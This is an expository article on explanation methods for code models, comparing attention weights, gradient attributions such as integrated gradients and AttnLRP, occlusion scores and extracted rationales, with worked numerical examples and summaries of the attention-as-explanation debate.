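# Explaining the predictions of code models: attention, gradient and occlusion scores compared with extracted rationales

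## Code models and the two forms of explanation

A code model is a neural network, now usually a transformer, that takes source code as input and predicts either the next piece of the program or a label for the whole program, such as "vulnerable". Programmers use code models mainly as autocompletion tools and coding assistants, and security teams use them to flag functions that may contain a flaw. The network computes each prediction from millions or billions of numerical parameters, and the output alone doesn't show which parts of the input mattered. Explanation methods try to identify those parts for one prediction at a time. Some methods score every piece of the input, while others pick out a small part that is enough by itself for the model to make the same prediction.

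### From program text to a prediction

A tokenizer first splits a program's text into tokens, the units a code model processes. Most tokenizers use a variant of byte-pair encoding, according to *From Where Words Come* (2026). This method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together in a large body of text. Common strings become single tokens, while rare ones stay split into several.

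These tokens need not follow the grammar of the programming language. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) points out that a compiler always splits `x+1` into a name, an operator and a number, whatever the spacing. A model's tokenizer splits code based on how frequently sequences of characters occur. In the paper's example, `.factorial` becomes `.factor` and `ial`, but with a space after the dot it becomes `.` and ` factorial`. Punctuation marks also merge with their neighbours. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a punctuation mark in real code ends in the middle of a longer token. For Python, the rate was 68% with the tokenizers of Qwen 3 and Llama 3, two families of open models, and 25% with that of Google's Gemma.

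Consider an unfinished line of Python, from a function that should return the area of a rectangle:

```
def area(width, height): return width *
```

One likely split gives ten tokens (␣ stands for a space): `def`, `␣area`, `(`, `width`, `,`, `␣height`, `):`, `␣return`, `␣width`, `␣*`. The split varies with the tokenizer. `width` after the bracket and `␣width` after `return` are different tokens, although a programmer sees one variable. The line stops right after the asterisk because the next space belongs to the token the model must predict. A prompt that ends partway through a token can distort the prediction badly. In Xu and colleagues' tests, leading models gave the correct continuation about a thousand times less probability for such prompts than when the prompt ended at a token boundary.

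From the ten tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, P(next token | t₁, …, t₁₀), and these probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that `␣height` receives 0.85 and `␣width` 0.06, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented). The model's prediction is then "height". To write a longer completion, the model appends the chosen token to the input and computes a new set of probabilities, so each generated token is a separate prediction and needs its own explanation. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) describes a tool that displays these probabilities as a model generates code. In one demonstration, the user sees the five most likely alternatives to `return` in a sorting function and swaps in `print`, and the model continues the program differently.

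A model that labels code makes a single prediction for the whole input. For example, *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) studies detectors that label an entire function as 1 (vulnerable) or 0 (not vulnerable). Developers want an explanation with the label because they can't tell from the label alone where in the function the problem lies.

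### Two answers to "why height?"

An attribution gives each input token a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) writes these scores as a vector φ that divides the credit for the prediction among the input features, with one number for each. A rationale is a subset of the input tokens from which the model makes the same prediction. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) defines the best rationale as the smallest subset S for which the predicted token is still the most probable one given only the tokens in S.

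For the area function, the two kinds of answer might look like this (again with invented figures):

| Token | Attribution | In the rationale? |
|---|---|---|
| `def` | 0.00 | no |
| `␣area` | 0.12 | no |
| `(` | 0.01 | no |
| `width` | 0.05 | no |
| `,` | 0.02 | no |
| `␣height` | 0.38 | yes |
| `):` | 0.01 | no |
| `␣return` | 0.02 | no |
| `␣width` | 0.07 | yes |
| `␣*` | 0.16 | yes |

The scores add up to 0.84, which is the difference between the model's output on the real input (0.85) and its output on a baseline input (0.01), an "empty" input such as a row of padding tokens. Many attribution methods, though not all, produce scores that sum to this difference. Choosing a different baseline can therefore change the scores.

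The scores rank tokens by importance, but they do not guarantee that the model would make the same prediction from the highest-scoring tokens alone. In the table these are `␣height`, `␣*` and `␣area`, and only a further test could show whether the model would still predict "height" from those three. The rationale does guarantee this, but it does not rank its tokens. Its guarantee covers only which token is most probable, so the probability of "height" could drop from 0.85 to 0.30 and the subset would still qualify, as long as no other token overtook it. There may also be more than one smallest subset, and Vafa and colleagues ask for only one.

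Some extracted rationales are obvious, and others are puzzling. Vafa and colleagues used their method to find that the language model GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality" in a sentence about a court ruling on the death penalty. Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, applied the method to code. For one prediction of `else`, the rationale contained `if`, as a programmer would expect, but also `Python`, `self`, `context`, an equals sign and a line break.

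Researchers commonly turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping the *k* highest-scoring tokens. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use this rule in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* to put both forms through the same tests. The conversion makes comparison possible, but it judges the scores by a standard of sufficiency that the scoring method may not have been designed to meet.

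"Rationale" here always means tokens extracted from the input, not an explanation the model writes about itself. Self-written explanations can omit what influenced the answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of eleven leading models acknowledged a user's suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it had changed their answer.

### What the methods read, and what access they need

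Four families of methods produce these explanations.

| Method | What it reads from the model | What it returns | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | The weights with which a transformer combines information from different tokens | A score per token | The model's internal attention weights |
| Gradient | How strongly the output responds to small changes in each token's numerical representation | A score per token | The model's parameters, to compute derivatives |
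| Occlusion (and its relatives LIME and Shapley values) | Outputs on copies of the input with tokens removed or replaced | A score per token or group of tokens | Outputs only: probabilities or, failing that, generated text |
| Extracted rationale | The probability of the predicted token given various subsets of the input | A subset of tokens | Probabilities for a token of the researcher's choosing; often also the parameters, to fine-tune the model on partial inputs |

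Access matters because companies keep the parameters of many of the strongest models private and offer only an interface for sending text and receiving replies. Researchers cannot get gradients or attention weights through such an interface, but they can sometimes get probabilities. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reports that some commercial interfaces return probabilities for the few most likely tokens and others return none. Rationale extraction needs the probability of a token that the researcher names, for hundreds of subsets of the input. A service may not provide this even if it gives the probability of the token it has just generated, a limitation that *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) encountered when testing subsets of an input.

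Removal-based scoring can work without probabilities. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) remove parts of a prompt and measure how much the generated text differs from the original output, a method that also works on closed models. Much of what researchers know about rationales for code comes from small open models. Khati and colleagues used models with 110 million and 400 million parameters, and it is uncertain how far their findings apply to the much larger models behind current coding assistants.

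### Faithfulness and plausibility

Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. Plausibility is how closely an explanation matches what a person would point to, or how convincing a person finds it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation can be coherent and persuasive yet miss the computations that produced the output.

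The area function shows how this could happen. A programmer asked why `height` comes next would point to the parameter list, where `height` is the only parameter not yet used. But a model trained on thousands of instances of `width * height` might predict `height` from `width *` alone. For such a model, the programmer's explanation would be plausible but unfaithful.

In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), Suneja, Zheng and colleagues trained neural networks to label functions as buggy or healthy. One function copied an array of eleven elements into a buffer with room for ten, and a network that scored 97 out of 100 on F1, a standard accuracy measure, correctly labelled it buggy. The researchers then removed tokens from the function for as long as the label held and the code still compiled. This eventually removed the copying statement, and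 the overflow with it, but the network still labelled the function buggy. Most programmers would explain the original label by pointing to the copying statement, which the network did not need.

The network in this case may still have learned something relevant, since the reduced program declared two arrays of mismatched size, which is half of the bug. It may also have used the copying statement in the full program, because a model can use evidence it doesn't need. Faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts from the language researchers Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. The degree is harder to measure than to define, and Shanklin and colleagues show that three established tests can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful.

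### How code differs from prose

Researchers developed most of these methods for images or ordinary text, and source code strains them in several ways. The most obvious is grammar. A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, the nested structure that runs from statements down to single names. For the area function the tree looks roughly like this:

```
function definition
├─ name: area
├─ parameters: width, height
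└─ body
   └─ return statement
      └─ multiplication
         ├─ left side: width
         └─ right side: (still missing)
```

A token can overlap more than one part of this tree. For example, `):` closes the parameter list and introduces the body. Esmaeili's tool handles such overlaps with a fixed priority order that ranks names above punctuation.

Removing the opening bracket from a function leaves text that no parser accepts, whereas an English sentence usually still reads well without a phrase like "on Tuesday". The damaged program is an out-of-distribution input, unlike the programs in the model's training data, so a change in the prediction may reflect the damage and not the loss of the information the token carried. Next-token models process unfinished programs all the time, but they rarely encounter programs with code missing from the middle. Suneja and colleagues avoided this problem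 by giving their networks only reduced programs that compiled, though this limits which tokens a method can test.

Code is also repetitive, because a programmer has to write a variable's name the same way at every use. In a longer function, `height` might occur six times before the model predicts it again. A method that removes one token at a time may score all six occurrences near zero, because the remaining five still support the prediction. A rationale might keep one occurrence and drop the rest, even if the model used all of them.

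Formatting takes up a substantial share of the tokens in a code input, though people barely notice it. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) found that line breaks made up 14.6% of the tokens for Claude 3.7 and 17.5% for Gemini 1.5, on average across programming languages, and indentation added a further 7.9% and 8.9%. Formatting also affects predictions. When Li and colleagues changed only spacing or the style of names, leaving the meaning of the program intact, the strongest of their nine models switched between a correct and an incorrect answer in about 6% of cases. An explanation that highlights a space may therefore be accurate about the model, even if it looks like noise.

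Explanations are sometimes easier to check for code than for most prose, because the correct evidence is on record. Collections of past security flaws often mark the lines that programmers later fixed, and researchers can compare an explanation with those lines. Pintore and colleagues describe a function whose flaw lies in a call to `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits. A detector correctly labelled the function vulnerable, but its attention scores were higher for other lines, including a call to `memcpy`, another copying routine. The detector may have learned to treat `memcpy` itself as a warning sign, because `memcpy` appeared in 766 of the 10,018 vulnerable samples in the training data and `strcpy` in only 36.

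That reading depends on the attention scores being faithful, and Pintore and colleagues themselves caution that raw attention can be unreliable. If an explanation misses the known fault, the fault's location alone cannot show whether the model relied on the wrong lines or the explanation is wrong about which lines the model used.

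## Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights take the least extra computation to get of any score from a code model whose internals are open, because the model already computes them for every prediction. Each input token gets a weight between 0 and 1, which is easy to read as a measure of the token's importance. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether that reading is right.

### From queries and keys to a weight

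A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's current vector. The query of token i and the key of token j determine how much of token j's value goes into the update of token i.

The head takes the dot product of query and key, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and divides it by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. A function called softmax then turns the results into weights:

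```
s(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d
A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, n))]
update of token i = A(i, 1) v_1 + … + A(i, n) v_n
```

A next-token model also applies a causal mask, which sets A(i, j) to zero for every token j that comes after i.

Suppose the input consisted only of `␣height`, `␣width` and `␣*`, with d = 4, and the query of `␣*` had dot products of 2.2, 0 and 0.8 with the three keys. Dividing by √4 gives 1.1, 0 and 0.4. The exponentials are about 3.00, 1.00 and 1.49, and dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.55, 0.18 and 0.27. With invented weights for the second row, the whole matrix is:

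| Token being updated | Weight on `␣height` | Weight on `␣width` | Weight on `␣*` | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `␣height` | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| `␣width` | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 |
| `␣*` | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Column sum | 1.95 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 3.00 |

A ranking of tokens has to use the attention each token receives, which is in its column of the attention matrix. Summing each row instead gives every token the same score, because softmax makes every row sum to one.

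Under a causal mask, column sums favor earlier tokens. `␣height` can receive attention from three rows and `␣*` from only one. Dividing each sum by the number of rows that could contribute gives 0.65, 0.39 and 0.27, which narrows the gaps. Another option is to use only the last row, because the model computes the next token from the final position. In that row `␣*` overtakes `␣width`, so the ranking depends on the scoring method even in this three-token example.

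### From thousands of weights to one score per token

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 of these matrices. For the ten tokens of the area function, the mask leaves 55 entries open in each matrix, which gives 7,920 weights in all. Reducing them to one score per token requires choosing which layers, heads and rows to use.

The choice of layer can matter when using attention weights as explanations. Vectors in the first layer still belong to individual tokens but are many steps from the prediction, while those in the last layer are close to the prediction but contain information from other tokens. In *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing*, Stevens and Su (2020) trained BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, and two of its variants to judge whether a sentence from a scientific paper needed editing.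 They then compared the models' attention with the words that professional editors had corrected. The agreement varied from layer to layer. SciBERT, a variant trained on academic papers, attended strongly to spelling errors in its early layers, while BERT's agreement with the editors dipped at layer 11, where much of the attention went to full stops.

Summing and averaging over heads rank tokens identically, since they differ only by a constant factor. Both can hide a specialised head. If one head puts 0.90 on `␣height` and the other eleven each put 0.02 on it, the average is 0.09. Summing and averaging can give different rankings when researchers combine token scores into scores for larger units. Stevens and Su summed the scores of the tokens in each word, so a word split into four tokens gets the total of four scores. The same problem arises with lines of code, for instance in LineVul,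 a vulnerability detector that ranks lines by attention.

The choice of rows depends on what the explanation is for. A model processes the whole prompt in one pass, and the rows from this pass show how information moved between tokens as the model built up its representation of the program. Each token it then generates adds one new row per head, which shows where the model drew information from at that step. Esmaeili's TokenScope uses these later rows to compute a token's "attention mass":

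```
AM_h(i) = [A_h(i+1, i) + … + A_h(N, i)] / (N − 1)
```

Here h is a head and N is the number of tokens. If the model had generated all three tokens in the example, `␣height` would score (0.40 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.48, `␣width` 0.09 and `␣*` zero. The divisor is the same for every token, so tokens near the end score low because few others follow them. Attention mass also measures how much later tokens attended to a token. To see why the model generated that token, a user needs the row from which the model predicted it instead.

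### Attention rollout

Adding up the layers ignores the fact that each one works on vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. Abnar and Zuidema proposed a way to trace the mixing back to the input, called attention rollout, in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Rollout also accounts for the residual connection, which carries each token's vector past the attention heads unchanged. In the version that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives, the two routes count equally:

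```
Â = 0.5 × (attention averaged over heads) + 0.5 × I
R = Â_L × … × Â_2 × Â_1
```

I is the identity matrix, which assigns each token entirely to itself, and L is the number of layers. For the matrix above, the last row of Â is 0.275, 0.09 and 0.635. If two layers both had this matrix, the last row of R would be 0.47, 0.13 and 0.40. Of the score for `␣height`, 0.09 × 0.20 = 0.018 comes from an indirect route, in which information passes from `␣height` to `␣width` in the first layer and from `␣width` to `␣*` in the second.

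Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as capacities in a network of pipes and computes the largest possible flow back to each input token. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout, so doubling the length of a program multiplies it by sixteen. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a rival method, left attention flow out of its tests on large language models for this reason.

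The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) points out that attention rollout assumes token vectors combine linearly, in proportion to the attention weights. The formula leaves out the rest of each layer's computation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of how attention passes information on, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

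Rollout also has a more serious limitation for explaining a single prediction: its scores do not depend on which output the model predicts, so they are the same for "why `height`?" as for "why not `width`?". *AtMan* tried to address this by appending the answer to the prompt and collecting attention only from the answer's positions. On questions about text passages, this version of rollout located the relevant text with an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which manipulates attention and measures the effect on the output. On images, it produced large false peaks at the last two image positions, perhaps because of the causal mask.

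### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights behave as explanations should. Most of their networks were recurrent networks that processed a text word by word in both directions, then used a single attention layer to average the resulting vectors into one. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news and medical records.

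"Attention is not Explanation" first compared the ranking of words by attention with two other rankings, one based on gradients and one on how far the output moved when a word was left out. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ was about 0.37 between attention and gradients and 0.30 between attention and removal. On questions about CNN articles, it was 0.20 and 0.16. Gradients and removal generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

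Jain and Wallace next changed only the attention weights of the trained network. Shuffling them among the words, 100 times per text, often barely changed the output, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", with practically the same output. They concluded that highlighting the attended words can mislead. The main exception was detecting diabetes in medical records, where a few telling words seem to have decided the positive predictions, and moving attention away from them did change the output.

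Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted label changed. In their recurrent models with attention over sentences, 84–90% of documents kept the same label both when the highest-weighted sentence was removed and when a random one was removed. They then removed items in ranked order until the label changed. Ranking by gradient usually required fewer removals than ranking by attention. In every model that mixed context into its word vectors before the attention layer, texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

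Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the substituted weights. They argued that a network learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else, whereas Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the rest of the network and searched for new ones separately for each text, so no actual network had produced them. The existence of a second explanation also does not prove the first one false.

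They proposed four tests of their own:

| What they changed | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed all weights at the same value and retrained | Accuracy (F1) | Almost no loss on one news task (0.964 to 0.960), a larger one on diabetes (0.775 to 0.706) |
| Retrained from eight random starting points | How much the weights vary by chance | Little variation on short film reviews, a lot on negative diabetes cases |
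| Gave the trained weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation | That network's F1 on diabetes | 0.753, against 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights |
| Trained a whole network to copy the predictions with different attention | F1, and distance from the original weights | Similar F1 with clearly different weights, though less extreme than Jain and Wallace's |

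The first test rules out some of the earlier evidence, since shuffling weights that a task doesn't need proves little. The third shows that attention weights carry some information about which words matter for the task. It does not show that the original network relied on the highest-weighted words in a particular text, as a faithful explanation would require. The fourth partly supports Jain and Wallace, and Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advised caution to anyone using attention to find the one true explanation of a prediction. Still, when they gave the simpler network the weights from the copying network, its F1 on diabetes fell to 0.503.

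*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) gives a likely reason why shuffling the attention weights had so little effect. In recurrent networks, the vectors for different words pointed in similar directions, so almost any weighted average of them was much the same. When the researchers trained networks to keep the vectors apart, accuracy stayed comparable and the output became sensitive to shuffling. Whether attention is informative therefore depends partly on the network, and results for one architecture may not hold for another.

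Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. A developer who wants to know which tokens mattered can use saliency methods, such as gradient and occlusion scores. These methods typically follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight reflects one point along the way. Computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass, so convenience is not a good reason to choose attention. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers judged attention by its agreement with gradients when they could have used the gradients.

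They argue from what the methods compute rather than from new measurements, and they acknowledge that saliency methods also have problems, including the out-of-distribution inputs that occlusion creates. They also accept that attention may be useful for other aims, such as finding out what individual heads do. Attention sometimes does better on plausibility. In Stevens and Su's tests, it matched the editors' corrections better than a gradient method did.

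### Shifting attention in generative models

The 2019 experiments used small classifiers with one or two attention layers. Today's code assistants have dozens of layers and generate text, so the old results may not apply to them. Two 2026 studies tested generative transformers directly, by changing their attention and checking whether the output changed accordingly.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested four models of up to 3.2 billion parameters on English text. In every layer and head, they added a constant to the score s(i, j) whenever token j was an article, preposition or punctuation mark. At the strongest setting, average attention to such tokens five positions back rose by 16–24%. The predictions of GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances and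 small losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out. The predictions of LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, though only two runs support that result.

Punctuation did matter in another experiment. Over a span of 80 tokens, inserting commas at clause boundaries lowered the probability GPT-2 gave the target word by 0.007, while inserting random content words lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya inferred that a punctuation mark contributes through the information its vector has gathered rather than the amount of attention it receives. However, they confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, and boosting every head at once may have disturbed heads that were already useful. The result is stronger evidence against using average attention to measure importance than against using the weights of any single head.

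Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, got a clear change in behaviour with a more selective intervention, on code. They obfuscated Java programs, which means making them harder to read without changing what they do, for example by renaming variables or adding code that has no effect. Models then had to decide whether a statement about a program's output was true or false. Their method, CodeSteer, works in four steps:

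1. A program analyser finds the parts of the code that both depend on the input and affect the output.
2. CodeSteer converts these parts into a relevance value p(j) for each token.
3. It multiplies each attention weight by (p(j) + ε)^β, where β sets the strength and ε is a tiny constant, and rescales the row to sum to one.
4. It does this only while the model is generating, in late layers, and in the roughly one quarter of heads there that already attend most to the relevant code.

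On one set of programs, obfuscation lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 76.5% to 64.0%, and steering raised it to 77.4%. The gain was smaller elsewhere. On another set, DeepSeek-6.7B's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 66.9% with obfuscation and rose only to 70.3% with steering. Prompting the models to focus on the same code usually helped less than steering, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

The effect of steering also depended on the kind of obfuscation. Renaming cut Qwen's accuracy to 40.2% on the first set, and steering brought it back up to 78.3%. But 40.2% is below chance on a true-or-false question, and malformed output was much more common among the wrong answers, so part of the recovery may come from better-formed answers. Steering didn't help with programs whose arithmetic Rong and colleagues had rewritten in an equivalent form (67.2% before, 67.1% after). The difficulty there lies within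 a single expression, and directing attention to the right lines doesn't help the model evaluate it.

The two studies are compatible, since attention in some late heads can affect what a model writes while a uniform boost to a whole class of tokens may have no effect. Neither result shows that ordinary attention scores are valid explanations. CodeSteer takes its relevance values from a program analyser, so its success shows which tokens help the model reach the right answer, not which tokens the model relied on before steering.

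### Why a high weight can mislead

A code model mixes information between tokens in every layer. By the later layers, a weight on `␣height` is a weight on the vector at that position, which may contain information from the whole function. Serrano and Smith's models without mixing are one sign that this matters. Jain and Wallace found another in simple networks that process each word separately before the attention layer. Attention agreed with gradients much better in these networks than in recurrent ones, at about 0.65 compared with 0.37 on film reviews.

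The weights also leave out the size of the value vectors they multiply. In the three-token example, `␣*` has a weight of 0.55 on `␣height` and 0.18 on `␣width`. If their value vectors had lengths of 0.2 and 2, the contributions would have lengths of 0.11 and 0.36, so `␣width` would contribute more than three times as much despite its lower weight. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions two corrections. Kobayashi and colleagues account for the size of the transformed vectors, and Brunner and colleagues remove the part of the attention pattern that cannot affect the head's output.

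Much of the attention goes to tokens that seem to carry little meaning. In the ordinary recurrent networks studied by Mohankumar and colleagues, punctuation received 23–34% of the attention on three datasets, though it made up only about 11% of the tokens. Transformers also tend to concentrate attention on the first few tokens of the input, whatever they are, a pattern called an attention sink. Dangal and Shakya came across this by accident in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Average attention fell by 90% between 5 and 80 tokens back, but at exactly 100 tokens back it jumped to 3.7 times its level at 5 tokens back, because that position sometimes coincided with the start of the text.

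Some tokens act as attention sinks, receiving high weight even when they are irrelevant to the prediction. A common explanation is that softmax forces each row of attention weights to sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to add must still put its weight somewhere. In code, this could make a licence comment or the opening `def` look decisive. Brackets and line breaks are harder to judge from attention weights alone, because a high weight could mean either that the token is a sink or that its vector holds a useful summary of the preceding code.

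### Attention in code models

Rong and colleagues measured the attention of individual heads in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as it answered questions about obfuscated programs, subtracting each head's attention to the written instructions from its attention to the code. When the model answered correctly, obfuscation shifted many heads in the last four layers towards the code. This shift was largely absent when it answered incorrectly. Steering concentrated the shift in a smaller set of heads, while others stayed more sensitive to the instructions. The link between the shift and correct answers is a correlation, and easier programs may produce both. A single average over heads can hide these differences between them.

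TokenScope preserves some of that detail by showing a generated token's attention mass for each head next to the average. It also lists the tokens that the generated token attended to and the later tokens that attended to it. It can combine attention over expressions, statements, lines or blocks of the syntax tree, and draw a heat map of the attention between these units. A user can follow a variable from its definition to its later uses without reading hundreds of separate weights. The structural view covers only Python so far.

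Esmaeili says attention alone is an incomplete proxy for how a model decides. TokenScope users can partly check a high score by replacing the token that received it and seeing whether the later code changes.

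## Gradient attribution

A gradient, unlike an attention weight, reflects the whole computation from an input token to the prediction. One backward pass, the same operation used in training, produces a vector for each token. The common ways of reducing that vector to a score can rank the same tokens differently.

### From a gradient to a token score

A code model first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Let e_i be the embedding of token i, and f the output to be explained, such as the probability of `␣height`. The gradient g_i contains one slope for each number in e_i. If the third slope is 0.4, raising the third number by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.004. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes these slopes as the coefficients of a first-order approximation, a straight-line estimate that holds near the actual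 input.

The two simplest scores are:

```
saliency(i)         = ‖g_i‖
input × gradient(i) = g_i · e_i
```

Saliency is the size of the gradient. The idea comes from image models, where *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) scored each pixel by its largest absolute gradient across the colour channels. For text, researchers usually score each token by the L1 norm of its gradient (the sum of the absolute values) or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares). Neither norm can be negative, so saliency doesn't show whether a token supports or opposes the prediction.

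Input-times-gradient does have a sign. It estimates how much the output would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slopes stayed the same all the way. Two tokens with invented two-number embeddings show how the choice of score affects the ranking:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `␣height` | (2, −1) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
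| `␣width` | (0.5, 1) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |

Saliency puts `␣height` first and input-times-gradient puts `␣width` first. Such disagreements also occur with real models. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which the word "eastwood" gets the highest score by the L2 norm and the lowest by input-times-gradient. A developer could not tell from these scores whether the model relied on actors' names.

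Gradient scores also depend on which output is differentiated. A next-token model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the logit for `␣height` shows what raises that logit, including tokens that raise the logit for `␣width` just as much. The gradient of the probability subtracts a weighted average of all the logits' gradients, so it comes closer to explaining why the model predicts `␣height` rather than another token. However, it shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1.

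### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient describes a function's slope only at the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with the function f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises until x = 1 and then saturates, staying flat at 1. Moving x from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at x = 2 is 0, so saliency and input-times-gradient both give x a score of 0.

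Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

```
IG(i) = (e_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(b + α(e − b)) dα
```

Here b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5. The score is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full change in the output.

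This is an instance of a general property called completeness:

```
IG(1) + … + IG(n) = f(e) − f(b)
```

The invented scores for the area function had this property.

Saturation is a realistic concern for code because code is repetitive. Suppose a detector's output is min(x₁ + x₂, 1), where x₁ and x₂ stand for two suspicious calls and both equal 1. Either call alone is enough to bring the output to its maximum of 1, so the gradient is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives each call 0.5.

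Software approximates the integral with a sum over discrete steps. For min(x, 1), five equal steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with f(e) − f(b) and to add steps if the two differ.

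Passing that check shows that the calculation is accurate, but not that the scores credit the right tokens, since any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives scores with the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with identical roles and values.

### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the slopes with rules. It starts with the output, treats it as a quantity of "relevance", and hands this back through the network one layer at a time until it reaches the input tokens. Ideally each layer passes on exactly as much as it receives, a property called conservation. Older versions had no suitable rules for attention. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out a set for transformers:

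| Operation in the network | How AttnLRP passes relevance back |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | To each input in proportion to its term in the sum |
| Activation function on a single number | All of it to that number |
| Attention weight times value | Half to the weight, half to the value |
| Softmax | By a first-order approximation, which leaves some relevance unassigned |
| Normalisation | Unchanged |

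AttnLRP divides the relevance of a sum among its terms in proportion to their values. If a sum of 4 consists of the terms 3 and 1 and has a relevance of 0.8, the first term gets 0.6 and the second 0.2. The method's main innovation is its rule for attention. An earlier variant by Ali and colleagues stopped the flow at the softmax, so only the values received relevance. In AttnLRP, half of the relevance continues through the attention weight to the queries and keys, and so reaches tokens that affected where the model attended. The softmax rule doesn't fully conserve relevance because softmax returns equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output can't be attributed to any input.

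AttnLRP needs about as much computation as one backward pass, far less than the dozens or hundreds that integrated gradients requires. Developers can run it with ordinary gradient software because, as *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) explains, changing the backward pass at certain operations makes LRP equivalent to a modified input-times-gradient. Sarpong and Commey note that a basic form of LRP coincides with input-times-gradient on networks made only of weighted sums, with no constants added, and ReLU functions (which replace negative numbers with zero). Any advantage LRP has over input-times-gradient in a transformer must therefore come from its rules for the other parts.

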